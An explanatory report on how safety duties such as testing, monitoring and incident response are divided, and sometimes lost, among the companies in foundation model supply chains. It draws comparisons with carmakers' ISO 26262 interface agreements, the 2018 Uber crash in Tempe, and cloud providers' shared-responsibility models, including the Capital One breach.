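# Accountability gaps in foundation model supply chains

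## The companies between a trained model and its users

A foundation model is a large AI model that one company trains on broad data and many other companies reuse in their own products. A bank's chatbot, a programming tool and software that drafts a doctor's notes can all run on the same model. Researchers call the companies between the trained model and the product's users an AI supply chain. Each company can affect how safely the product behaves, and each may assume that another has checked that it is safe. An accountability gap is a safety duty in this chain that no party performs, or for which no one can hold any party responsible.

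Faults in a service pass down the supply chain to the products that use it. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) gives the example of a facial recognition service that works poorly on some groups of people, where every application built on the service inherits the weakness. The makers of those applications may learn of the weakness only when something odd happens, and even then they may struggle to tell where it arose or what they can do about it.

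### One product and the companies behind it

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen et al., 2025) describes an app that transcribes and summarises visits to the doctor. One organisation trains the language model, the app's maker trains it further, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data for that further training, so there are four contributors before any clinic buys the app. Suppose a separate company does each job, and a clinic buys the result as a note-taking assistant.

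The model developer trains and releases the foundation model. The developer chooses the training data, decides which requests the model should refuse, and can change the behaviour of many products at once by releasing a new version. It knows how it built and tested the model, but may not know that anyone uses the model to summarise consultations.

The fine-tuner comes next and trains the existing model further on its own data, here transcripts of consultations. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The fine-tuner can compare the model before and after its own work, but it usually knows little about the original training. Hopkins and colleagues liken the result to a blended soup rather than a Lego construction, because nobody can cleanly separate the developer's contribution from the fine-tuner's given only the finished model.

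The integrator turns the model into a product. It adds speech recognition, a template for the note, a connection to the patient records and a screen for the doctor. It also writes a system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every request and that end users usually do not see. The integrator can rewrite those instructions in an afternoon or replace the model. It can read its own prompts and logs, but its access to the model may be limited to sending requests and receiving text.

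The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that puts the finished product to use. It decides which doctors use the assistant, for which patients, and whether somebody must read each note before it enters the record. Its staff are the only people in the chain who were at the appointment, so they are best placed to notice that a note lists a drug nobody mentioned. However, they can rarely change more than a few of the assistant's settings.

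Some chains also include a model host, which is a company, often a cloud provider, that runs someone else's model and sells access to it. One company may hold several of these roles. Google, for example, trains models, hosts other developers' models and sells finished products. Statutes define the roles differently, so a company's legal category may not match the work it does.

The party nearest the patient often has the least power. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Brown (2023) warned that companies selling directly to customers may be small businesses and will not always have the power, access or capability to deal with every risk.

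Several companies can shape one answer through the system prompt. A developer may set instructions, and the integrator and others then add their own. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar et al., 2025) points out that each contributor generally sees only its own text, so there may be no one who knows everything the model has been told. The study used six commercial models and 50 descriptions of demographic groups, and put the same information about the user either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. All six models described people with more bias when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference grew with model size. In a second set of tasks, where the models ranked groups to allocate resources, system prompts could also push the rankings further from the baseline.

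Newer models may well score differently, but the arrangement that Neumann and colleagues describe does not depend on the scores. It also limited their own study, because they could write the deployer's system prompts but could not read the developers'. In the clinic's case, a line such as "the patient is an elderly migrant" might improve a note or distort it, and only the integrator who added the line would know to check.

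### Three ways to release a model

How much each company can see and change depends heavily on how the developer releases the model.

Under the first arrangement, the developer keeps the model on servers it controls and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the model. The developer can update or withdraw the model centrally. Cobbe and colleagues found that providers of such services commonly reserve the right to change, withdraw or cancel them at will. The developer can also keep records. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, by default keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain customers' prompts and the model's responses.

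A clinic has good reasons to want no record of its prompts and responses. OpenAI offers eligible customers "zero data retention", under which it discards prompts and responses after processing and its staff cannot review them. This privacy makes some safety risks harder to detect. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions, while the company's existing safeguards for these customers examined each interaction alone. OpenAI previewed a new system meant to detect more of these risks while keeping its privacy promise.

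A cloud host adds another company between the developer and the integrator. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells access to many developers' models through its Bedrock service. An AWS support article, *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, says that it does not, and that developers cannot enter the accounts in which their models run. But according to AWS's *Data retention*, customers choose whether the service keeps prompts and outputs, and if they don't choose, each model's default applies. One available setting lets AWS keep the data and share them with the model's developer, and certain models require that setting. Two clinics with assistants from the same integrator could therefore have different companies reading their traffic, depending on the model and on a setting that neither clinic has heard of. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*,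 AWS also runs automated checks and, in limited circumstances, stores or reviews inputs and outputs, but it holds the customer responsible for their content.

The remaining route is to publish the weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement. AWS notes that a standalone copy of DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, processes data locally and independently of DeepSeek's own data collection. This suits a clinic that wants patient data to stay in the building, but the developer learns nothing from the model's use and cannot recall a faulty copy.

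| Release route | Who can alter the model | Who can read its traffic | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer; customers only as far as it offers fine-tuning | The integrator; the developer, within its retention terms | The developer, for everyone; the integrator, for its own product |
| Cloud host | The developer, by supplying new versions; customers where the host offers fine-tuning | The integrator; the host in limited cases; the developer where sharing applies | The host, on its own service; the integrator, for its own product |
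| Downloadable weights | Anyone who holds a copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |

The routes can overlap, since cloud hosts also offer open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights does not make the rest of the chain visible. Neumann and Singh observe in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that an auditor can inspect an open model closely and still know nothing about the filters, databases and instructions that other companies have placed around it.

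### Three duties, and what it means to hold one

Three safety duties recur in every such chain. Alignment testing checks whether a model behaves as intended, which includes refusing harmful requests, following its instructions, and not deceiving anyone or overstepping its authority. A tester of the note-taking assistant might check that it marks inaudible passages instead of inventing their content, or that it does not change a prescription it was only asked to record. Monitoring means gathering and examining evidence of how the product behaves in use. Incident response means that after a failure, somebody must contain the problem, inform the people affected, and find and correct the cause.

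The duties depend on one another. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) argues that outcomes need continuous monitoring because systems often do well in tests before release and then behave unpredictably in real settings. But monitoring achieves little if no one outside the clinic sees the results. Brown's explainer stressed that a deployer needs a way to report problems back up the chain to whichever supplier can best fix them.

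To say that a company "has" one of these duties can mean three things. The company may do the work. It may be the accountable party, which must make sure the work happens and answer for it if it does not. Or it may be legally liable, which means that a court can order it to compensate someone for harm. If the integrator hires a laboratory to test the assistant, the laboratory does the testing, but the integrator remains accountable to the clinic for whether the tests were adequate. If a wrong note injures a patient, a court might still find the clinic liable. An integrator that skips its tests is accountable for skipping them even if nobody is harmed, though there may be no one who can sue it.

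Cobbe and colleagues treat accountability as a mechanism in which a party gives an account of its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, which considers the account and can impose consequences. Unlike a published list of AI principles, which has none of these elements, a contract may have them all if the customer can demand evidence and can withhold payment or terminate the contract when the evidence is poor.

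### The accountability horizon

The quality of an account depends on the information behind it, and information is not passed far along these chains. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which a party cannot see. A company generally knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps those companies' own partners. The clinic knows its integrator and may have heard which developer's model is inside. It is unlikely to know that a fine-tuner worked on the model before the integrator received it, or whose transcripts the fine-tuner used.

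Assessing a risk requires knowing both how a company made the system and how people will use it. The developer has much of the first kind of knowledge, and the clinic has much of the second. If a company obtains both, its knowledge goes out of date with the next model update. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk management approaches are arguably unsuitable for such supply chains.

That conclusion is stronger than their argument supports, because part of the horizon is a matter of choice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a user may not learn of a risk. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not realise it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only from the combination of several suppliers' work. A contract can compel suppliers to disclose what they know, but somebody has to test the assembled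 product to find risks that no supplier has noticed.

Neumann and Singh describe a hypothetical case of such a combination. An employee tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines, another classifies the situation as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a response to the crisis. The exchange ends with a formal report on file. Each component may have done roughly what its maker intended.

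People inside the chain also learn to ignore what happens outside their own part of it. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022), based on interviews with 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects, traces this habit to modularity, which means dividing software into parts so that someone working on one can ignore how the others work inside. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but saw preventing it as someone else's job. People who made general tools compared themselves to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses it to produce gun barrels. An engineer who built translation demonstrations from existing components expected the next engineer to handle bias, and said "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Further down the chain, the technical lead of a firm selling virtual-reality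 training to defence clients was glad that programme managers kept him away from users.

The sample is small, all but one of the participants were men, and the interviews predate the boom in products built on language models, so they cannot show how common the attitude is now. They do show that it can occur at every position in a chain, including the one closest to the customer, so passing a duty downstream does not guarantee that whoever receives it will accept it. However, engineers took an interest in downstream harm when it threatened their firm's reputation or when they knew their customers. The virtual-reality firm had met most of its customers in person, but its technical lead did not expect this to continue as the firm grew.

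### How large and how concentrated the chain is

Until recently, most claims about the structure of AI supply chains rested on examples. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) attempts to measure that structure. The researchers started with 36 foundation model developers and collected more than 13,000 public documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. They then used a language model to extract who supplies, funds, owns or works with whom. After filtering, the map contains 4,520 organisations and 37,472 relationships. The researchers checked 50 extracted relationships by hand. They confirmed 45, found a wrong detail in one, and could no longer check the sources for the other four.

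The best-connected 10% of companies account for about 80% of all ties and about 85% of ties that concern models. The model part of the map includes 1,204 companies, but it is as concentrated as a market of about 28 equal-sized companies.

The map shows concentration partly because a search that starts from 36 large developers will find many ties to large developers. It also counts relationships without accounting for their size, and Cen and colleagues think that weighting them by revenue would probably show even more concentration. They report that concentration is rising even as the number of companies grows. Two of their three measures support this, after a dip in 2023. The third measure is the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same concentration. It has also risen, which on its own would suggest less concentration, but this number tends to rise as a network grows.

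Concentration can both help and hinder accountability. A handful of developers and hosts could improve testing or reporting for thousands of products by changing their own practice. But a customer may depend entirely on a developer that has thousands of other customers and little need to keep any one of them. Cobbe and colleagues describe the usual result as a take-it-or-leave-it contract. A small integrator that wants advance notice of model changes or a copy of the test results has little bargaining power.

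The map also gives a sense of how many organisations may be beyond a developer's view. Cen and colleagues counted only ties in which one organisation supplies another, and found 852 organisations two steps downstream of OpenAI. Not all of them use an OpenAI model, since the company in between may supply something else. The map may also miss some organisations, because private contracts do not appear in public documents. It has the least detail far from the large developers, where a clinic and its software supplier would be.

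### Three kinds of gap

Suppose an AI assistant writes a wrong dose into a patient's record, and a doctor acts on it. Accountability gaps have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another, but the doctor and patient can't tell them apart.

Sometimes nobody was assigned the duty. The developer tested the foundation model, the fine-tuner tested how its model transcribed medical terms, and the integrator tested the screens and the connection to the records. No one tested whether the whole system copies doses correctly when the patient's file and the conversation disagree. Neumann and Singh find this pattern in published audits of AI systems, which mostly examine either a model and its separate components or a finished application from the outside, and seldom examine how the parts interact. In these cases, the companies need to assign the missing work to someone.

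In other cases a contract does name a party, but that party lacks the information or the power to do what it has promised. A clinic may have agreed to monitor the accuracy of its notes, yet not be told when the underlying model changes or be able to restore the old version. Percy and d'Avila Garcez describe a similar problem for a therapist who supervises several chatbots at once, takes over when an alert sounds, and is responsible when things go wrong without having had a real chance to intervene. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes to allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, but these criteria often point to different companies. The clinic knows that the dose is wrong, but only the integrator or the developer can correct the cause. Either the duty has to pass to a company that can fulfil it, or the company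 that holds the duty has to be given the means to do so.

A gap can also arise when a capable party has a duty and does it badly, but nobody can make it answer for the failure. In this case, the integrator was monitoring the notes and had the logs, but overlooked a month of wrong doses. Its contract with the clinic excludes liability for the content of notes, and the developer's terms exclude liability to the integrator. Cobbe and colleagues report that AI service providers widely disclaim legal accountability for what happens through the use of their services, much as software vendors did in the 1990s. Better information would not close this gap, because the integrator already had it. The clinic lacks a forum that can demand an explanation and penalize a poor one.

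## How carmakers and suppliers divide safety work

Carmakers have divided safety work among companies for much longer than AI developers have. A car that brakes by itself for a pedestrian may use a camera from one supplier, a radar from another and brakes from a third, and the carmaker has to make them work together. If the car fails to brake, each supplier may be able to show that its part worked as specified.

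Carmakers and suppliers divide safety work mainly through ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011. It covers functional safety, which means protection against hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics or software. Part 8, clause 5 of the second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers relations between companies. Its central document is the Development Interface Agreement, in which a customer and a supplier record who does which safety work and what evidence they exchange.

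The customer is often the carmaker, but the clause applies at every level of the supply chain. A radar maker that hires a software firm becomes a customer and needs the same arrangement with that firm. A written agreement should therefore assign each duty in the chain to a named company, even one the carmaker has never heard of.

### The agreement step by step

The work starts before there is a contract. The customer must evaluate whether the supplier can develop parts of comparable complexity and risk. ISO 26262 grades risk by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D demanding the greatest reduction in risk. Evidence of the supplier's capability can include its quality management system, its past performance and the results of earlier safety assessments. Gerstmayr (2014) adds, in *DIA und die Schnittstelle zwischen OEM und Lieferant*, a conference talk on the 2011 edition,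 that the customer's request for a quotation must contain both a formal request to comply with the standard and the safety goals or requirements that apply to the part. The supplier therefore knows what safety work it is taking on before it quotes a price.

The two companies then write the agreement. The standard lists eleven things it must contain, and a podcast for safety engineers, Applied FuSa's *Development Interface Agreement* (2025), goes through each. Each company appoints a safety manager, and the agreement names both.

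Next, the companies decide together which of the standard's activities apply, which engineers call tailoring. A supplier that delivers only software can usually skip the part of the standard about hardware. A company can also carry out an activity differently than the standard describes if it can justify the change. The companies have to agree on these decisions because one company's shortcut can make its results useless to the other, or the other may not accept the justification.

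The agreement then lists each side's safety activities and each party's responsibility for them. A note in the standard suggests the categories responsible, accountable, support, inform and consult, though companies may agree on others. For a radar, one line might make the supplier responsible for testing whether the radar detects its own faults, and the carmaker accountable for approving the results.

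The companies also have to agree on what evidence they will exchange. *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management*, by Frese (of Ford), Hatebur and colleagues, describes how this works in practice. For each document, the companies decide who is responsible for it, when the other side sees it, and whether the other side gets the full version, gets a short version or can only read it on site. They also set the level of review, from a spot check to formal approval. A supplier can therefore keep its designs on its own premises and still let the customer check them.

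The standard includes an example agreement in an annex. Gerstmayr reproduces parts of the 2011 version, which concerns a hardware component rated ASIL C. Three of its exchanges look roughly like this:

| Activity | What the customer provides | What the supplier provides |
|---|---|---|
| Select the supplier | A proposed agreement for the project | The team's skills and qualifications, the company's rules and tools, and preliminary plans |
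| Settle concerns before acceptance | Questions, for example about gaps in skills | Revisions that address the concerns |
| Develop the system | The technical safety concept, relevant design and hardware specifications, and a description of how hardware and software connect | Questions about conflicts and omissions, technical limitations, change requests, and updated models of how the part can fail |

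In the last row, the carmaker and supplier exchange information throughout development. The carmaker sends specifications, and the supplier is expected to report any that conflict or that the part cannot meet.

The agreement must specify who performs the safety validation, the check on whether the finished vehicle's safety measures reduce the risk enough. According to Applied FuSa, the carmaker is generally fully responsible for this because it is the carmaker's vehicle, and a sensor supplier would usually only help. The agreement also records numerical targets for hardware faults. The customer usually sets these targets, and the supplier confirms them by signing.

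Somebody must then assess whether the supplier's part achieves functional safety. In Gerstmayr's account of the 2011 edition, the customer does this for parts rated ASIL C or D. Applied FuSa explains that under the 2018 edition the customer is not automatically responsible for the assessment, and the supplier may do it internally or hire an outside firm. The agreement must still allow an auditor chosen by the customer to audit the supplier at its premises.

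Frese and colleagues recommend that assessors read engineering documents, because an assessment can easily become a review of presentations. For each technical safety requirement from the carmaker, the assessors can look up the supplier's corresponding requirement and check that the supplier understood the original correctly. They can rely on spot checks for more detailed levels of the design. The assessors then recommend that the carmaker accept the part, accept it with conditions or reject it.

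Development ends when production begins, but faults can appear years later. The clause therefore covers the agreement on production, operation, service and decommissioning under a separate heading. Gerstmayr recommends putting these arrangements into the Development Interface Agreement itself, at the point where the companies plan the safety lifecycle.

### What the standard leaves open

The standard requires the companies to divide the work but does not specify how. Frese and colleagues explain that it sets no method for splitting technical responsibilities because it has to suit many kinds of project. A presentation from Automotive SPIN (2021), an Italian automotive software group, points out that even the hazard analysis could fall to the supplier. That analysis identifies what could go wrong and how dangerous it would be, and the safety requirements follow from it. The presentation does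 not treat the missing split as a defect. Safety is a property of the whole system, so no fixed division of labour could suit every system.

The standard does specify some of the checks. Gerstmayr notes that if the supplier carries out the hazard analysis, the customer must verify it. The company responsible for developing the overall function writes the functional safety concept, and both companies must agree to it.

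Companies can divide the work by parts, by functions, by stages of the vehicle's life or by stages of development, and Gerstmayr's talk presents all four as inputs to the agreement. Dividing it by parts alone can split a function between companies, although it is convenient because every company already has a parts list. In one of his examples, 80% of the application software sits in a subsystem and 20% in the vehicle's own controller. If each company tests only its own share, no one tests the whole function, just as no one tested how the whole note-taking assistant copied doses.

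Because the standard leaves so much open, much depends on how carefully companies write the agreement. According to Applied FuSa, the agreement is surprisingly often just a table listing the standard's documents, who produces each one, and how the companies exchange it. Such a table can satisfy the requirements on tailoring, validation, assessment and audits, and a cover page usually names the safety managers. But it does not adequately cover the activities themselves, information outside the listed documents, or the numerical hardware targets, and it omits the methods and tools the companies need to work together.

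Assigning a document to one company does not assign the activities behind it, and several companies may have to contribute to the same document. If the table makes the supplier responsible for a test report, it still does not specify who must provide the test vehicle, who chooses the driving situations, or who decides what happens after a failed test. The supplier could deliver its report on time after testing only the situations that were easy to arrange.

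*The Development Interface Agreement playbook*, by the engineering consultancy LHP, lists four common failures at audit. In some cases, nobody is responsible for some of the confirmation measures, which check whether the safety work itself is adequate. In others, the agreement does not cover tools and data handover, does not define its scope for the particular vehicle function, or has no working procedure for updates.

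Neither source counts how many agreements have these faults. The podcast is based on its makers' experience, and a consultancy has a commercial interest in the subject. But their complaints fit the difficulties that Frese and colleagues describe from inside the industry: documentation is scattered, companies follow different processes, and one company's document may depend on another's unfinished one. Frese and colleagues propose a shared list of documents, a map of dependencies between milestones, and a sheet for tracking progress. Better paperwork probably makes missing work easier to notice. They report that pilot projects in chassis electronics and driver assistance went well, but they give no figures on faults or accidents that would show whether the paperwork makes cars safer.

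### Parts built before the vehicle is known

This division of work requires a customer who can tell the supplier what the part is for. A company that sells the same chip or operating system to many carmakers may finish its product before it knows who will buy it. ISO 26262 calls such a product a safety element out of context. It exempts such off-the-shelf products from the clause on interface agreements, since there was no customer to agree with during development. The supplier works from assumptions about the final system instead of a customer's requirements. The customer must then confirm that those assumptions hold in the vehicle where it uses the product.

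These are often called assumptions of use. Embedded Computing Design's *Managing functional safety in complex automotive supply chains* gives the example of Arteris, which licenses designs for parts of computer chips. Kurt Schuler, then its vice president of marketing, said the company does not know the final system's safety goals, so it has to document its assumptions. He saw the Development Interface Agreement as effectively an agreement on how the customer will use the design. A supplier may therefore want a signature even though the standard has an exemption for such products, because the listed assumptions only offer protection if the customer reads them.

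Suppose a chip can detect an internal fault and raise a warning signal. The chipmaker assumes that the customer's software will check for the signal every 10 milliseconds and stop using the chip's output if the signal appears. The customer's engineers reuse older software that checks every 200 milliseconds. Both the chip and the software pass their tests. When a fault occurs on a motorway, the car may act on wrong data for up to 200 milliseconds, during which it travels about six metres.

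If the customer compares the list of assumptions with its design before production, it can solve the problem with ordinary engineering. It can make its software check more often, ask for a different chip, or show that the delay is harmless in this vehicle. If nobody makes the comparison, more testing by either company alone will probably not help, because each tests against its own idea of how the other's product behaves. A software update can also make a true assumption false, so the customer has to repeat the comparison when the design changes.

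The developer of a foundation model is in much the same position as Arteris. The developer might assume that a doctor reads every note before it enters the patient's record, but only the integrator and the clinic can check this. The chipmaker's product stays the same after delivery, whereas a developer that runs its own model can change it while customers are using it.

### Vulnerabilities found after the sale

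A part that was secure when the carmaker bought it can become insecure without changing, because someone discovers a new way to attack it. The period after the sale therefore matters more in cybersecurity than a development agreement might suggest. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), usually known as ISO/SAE 21434, has a counterpart to the Development Interface Agreement called the cybersecurity interface agreement, in which the customer and supplier agree how to divide cybersecurity activities. The standard also covers vulnerability management until support ends, incident response, updates and the end of support.

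The German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) has published a template for these agreements, VDA's *Automotive Cyber Security* (2021). It goes through the standard's work products, meaning the documents and other results that the activities produce. For each one, the template marks whether the supplier, the customer or both are responsible, and it has further columns for who approves the result, who supports the work and who is kept informed. These are four of its rows:

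| Work product | Responsible | What the companies exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability analysis | Supplier and customer | A short version |
| Incident response plan | Supplier | A short version, with the full document available on site |
| Validation report | Customer | A short version, with the full document available on site |
| Procedures for announcing the end of cybersecurity support | Supplier and customer | A short version, with the full document available on site |

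The template assigns much of the work after the sale to both companies. Both choose which sources to watch for news of weaknesses, and both sort the reports that come in. According to a note, they should inform each other or agree on how much information is enough to trigger an event or incident. Without such a threshold, a supplier might wait for proof that an attack works when the carmaker wanted to hear of the first suspicion.

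However, a row marked for both companies can hide the gap that the agreement is meant to close. It may mean that each company analyses its own part, that they produce one analysis together, or that each expects the other to start. A note in the template settles this for the threat analysis, which identifies possible attacks before the part is built. The carmaker is responsible, and the supplier checks the carmaker's work against a generic analysis of its own part. The note on the vulnerability analysis does not divide the work. Companies that use the template should specify who does what, because they will have little time to negotiate once a new weakness is found.

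*The Cybersecurity Interface Agreement (CIA) and why you need one* (2026), a guide from the technology consultancy Sii, reports that companies often overlook vulnerability management and incident response after the sale because these duties are not part of core product development. Sii advises companies to agree in advance on deadlines for disclosing a vulnerability, response times for questions and fixes, and how to escalate an incident. It also advises them to list the people to call, who are often not the engineers who developed the product. Writing the whole agreement can take months.

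Practitioners disagree about how many companies one agreement should cover. Sii insists on exactly two companies per agreement, which it believes prevents ambiguity about who owes what to whom. Under this rule, if a carmaker has one direct supplier and that supplier has two suppliers, the chain would need three agreements. Applied FuSa, writing about functional safety, thinks one agreement can usefully cover several suppliers and how they divide work among themselves.

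Separate agreements are easier to enforce as contracts, but the two suppliers at the bottom of Sii's chain have no agreement with each other, even if their products interact. The company in the middle has to keep its agreements consistent. It has a strong reason to do this well, since Sii warns that the carmaker will hold it accountable even for its suppliers' work. An integrator that buys a model from one company and speech recognition from another is in the same position.

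VDA notes that the standard also supports compliance with UNECE R 155, a United Nations regulation on vehicle cybersecurity. Carmakers must comply with it to get type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. A carmaker that cannot explain how it manages cybersecurity could therefore be refused that approval, in addition to facing a dispute with a supplier.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. Volvo had equipped the car to detect pedestrians, warn of collisions and brake automatically, but these functions switched off when Uber's system took over.

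According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Volvo gave Uber access to its driver assistance system so that the system would deactivate automatically. Both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's own system because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. Volvo also had not designed the brake module to decide which command should take priority if both systems sent braking commands.

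According to the Board's full account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross into the car's path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

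The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second in such cases, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the second began.

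After the pause, the system would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually. The design thus ruled out emergency braking just to make a crash less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Volvo later tested how its own system would have responded in 20 simulations that varied the woman's walking speed and angle. Without any action by the driver, automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulated warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before.

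Volvo ran these simulations on its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The car was also travelling close to 43 miles per hour, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian function worked. But the NTSB cites a test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, that recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The simulations may overstate how often the car would have stopped in time, but they and the Thatcham test both suggest that Volvo's system would at least have made the impact less severe.

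The brake module's design amounted to an assumption of use that only one system would issue emergency braking commands. Uber's addition of its own system made that assumption false. The companies noticed the conflict and resolved it by switching off Volvo's system, but this also removed a protection. Somebody then had to establish whether Uber's system and its operator could do everything Volvo's system had done. They could not, because Volvo's system would brake to soften an unavoidable impact and Uber's would not. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety redundancy without replacing its full capabilities.

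Uber and Volvo resolved the technical conflict between their systems after the crash. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency, and the companies agreed which system would have priority in which circumstances. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking stayed on. Uber had also removed the one-second delay and allowed its own system to brake hard even when that could only reduce the impact. The new tests were much less demanding, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, but they showed that the two systems could run together.

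A Development Interface Agreement would not necessarily have exposed the problem. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in series-production vehicles and expressly excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system works when nothing is broken. Uber's vehicle was a test vehicle, and its driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Volvo's system was off because both companies wanted it off. To expose the problem, they would have needed to write down what protection was lost by switching it off and name someone to show that an adequate replacement existed.

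The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, which was streaming a television show. It did not find that the interface caused the crash. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

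The Board also named contributing factors. Most concerned Uber, which had not adequately assessed safety risks, overseen its operators, or guarded against people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, and a few months before the crash it had reduced the crew from two people to one. The remaining factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing. The statement of probable cause doesn't mention Volvo or the deactivated braking, though the Board found separately that deactivating the braking increased the risk of testing on public roads.

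## How cloud providers and customers divide security work

Cloud providers, which rent out computers, storage and software over the internet, have too many customers to negotiate with each one the way a carmaker negotiates with each supplier about a particular part. Instead, they use a shared responsibility model, in which each provider publishes a single division of security duties that applies to everyone who uses a given service. AI companies already work under this model when they rent cloud computers, and providers such as Microsoft have extended it to AI services.

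### How the division changes with the service

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* separates security "of" the cloud, which is AWS's job, from security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. AWS protects the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services. The customer protects what it puts on those services, and the amount of work depends on which ones it rents.

Suppose the integrator behind the note-taking assistant rents virtual machines from AWS's Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2). Each behaves like a separate computer, and the integrator must update its operating system, maintain its applications and configure the firewall that AWS provides. If the integrator also keeps its recordings in S3, AWS's storage service, AWS runs the operating system and platform for that service. The integrator must still classify its data, choose how to encrypt it and decide who may read it.

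Google Cloud sorts its services into similar categories, and the provider's share of the work grows as the service becomes more complete:

| Type of service | What the provider secures | What the customer secures |
|---|---|---|
| Rented machines, storage and networks (infrastructure as a service) | The physical sites and underlying infrastructure | Most of the rest, such as operating systems, applications, access and data |
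| A managed platform on which the customer runs its own application (platform as a service) | The infrastructure and more of the controls above it | Its data and users' devices, plus a share of application controls and access management |
| Finished software, such as email (software as a service) | Most of the system | Who has access, and what data they store |

The customer keeps some duties in every row, which Microsoft lists as data, endpoints (the devices people use to connect), accounts and access management.

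AWS and its customers share other duties. AWS fixes flaws in its own infrastructure, customers fix flaws in their operating systems and applications, and each trains its own staff. This division is clearer than a row marked "both" in the carmakers' cybersecurity template, because AWS specifies who does which part.

The arrangement has advantages for customers. Microsoft argues that organisations running their own data centres often lack the money and staff to meet all their security duties, and that a provider can take over many of them. A small clinic, for example, is unlikely to guard a server room as well as AWS does.

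The shared responsibility model divides security work by layers of technology. Google Cloud points out that many businesses use several types of service at once and have to work out for themselves how the controls interact. It also acknowledges that incident management is often overlooked and that the two sides' responsibilities for it "aren't easily defined". Each side also has an accountability horizon, a limit to what it can oversee. According to ITPro's *Shared fate vs shared responsibility*, customers lack oversight of a tool's underlying security, while the provider lacks oversight of how securely customers use it.

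### Capital One and the firewall that passed on requests

In 2019 an intruder copied personal data that Capital One, a large US bank, kept on AWS. The data covered people who held or had applied for the bank's credit cards, 106 million in total according to Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020).

Under AWS's model, Capital One had to configure the software on its rented machines and decide what each machine could access. AWS had to secure the underlying services, including the metadata service. Software on a cloud machine often needs credentials to open files stored elsewhere, and the metadata service supplies temporary ones on request so that programmers don't have to write permanent passwords into their code.

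One of the bank's programs was a web application firewall, which screens requests before they reach a website. Journalist Brian Krebs's site, Krebs on Security (2019), reported that Capital One had misconfigured the firewall in a way that let an outsider make it relay requests to the metadata service. The bank had also given the firewall permission to list and read all the files in any of the bank's storage folders, which was more access than it needed.

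The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) describes how Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, used such mistakes. She scanned the public side of AWS customers' servers for firewalls that let outside commands through. She then sent commands that returned credentials, used them to list the customers' storage folders, and copied the contents to a server at her home. The indictment dates the copying of Capital One's data to 22 March 2019.

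The trick with the firewall is known as server-side request forgery (SSRF). AWS had given the metadata service an address that only software running on the machine could reach. The service therefore had an assumption of use, in the carmakers' sense, that any request reaching it was legitimate. The firewall ran on the machine, so the service answered its request, even though an outsider had originated it.

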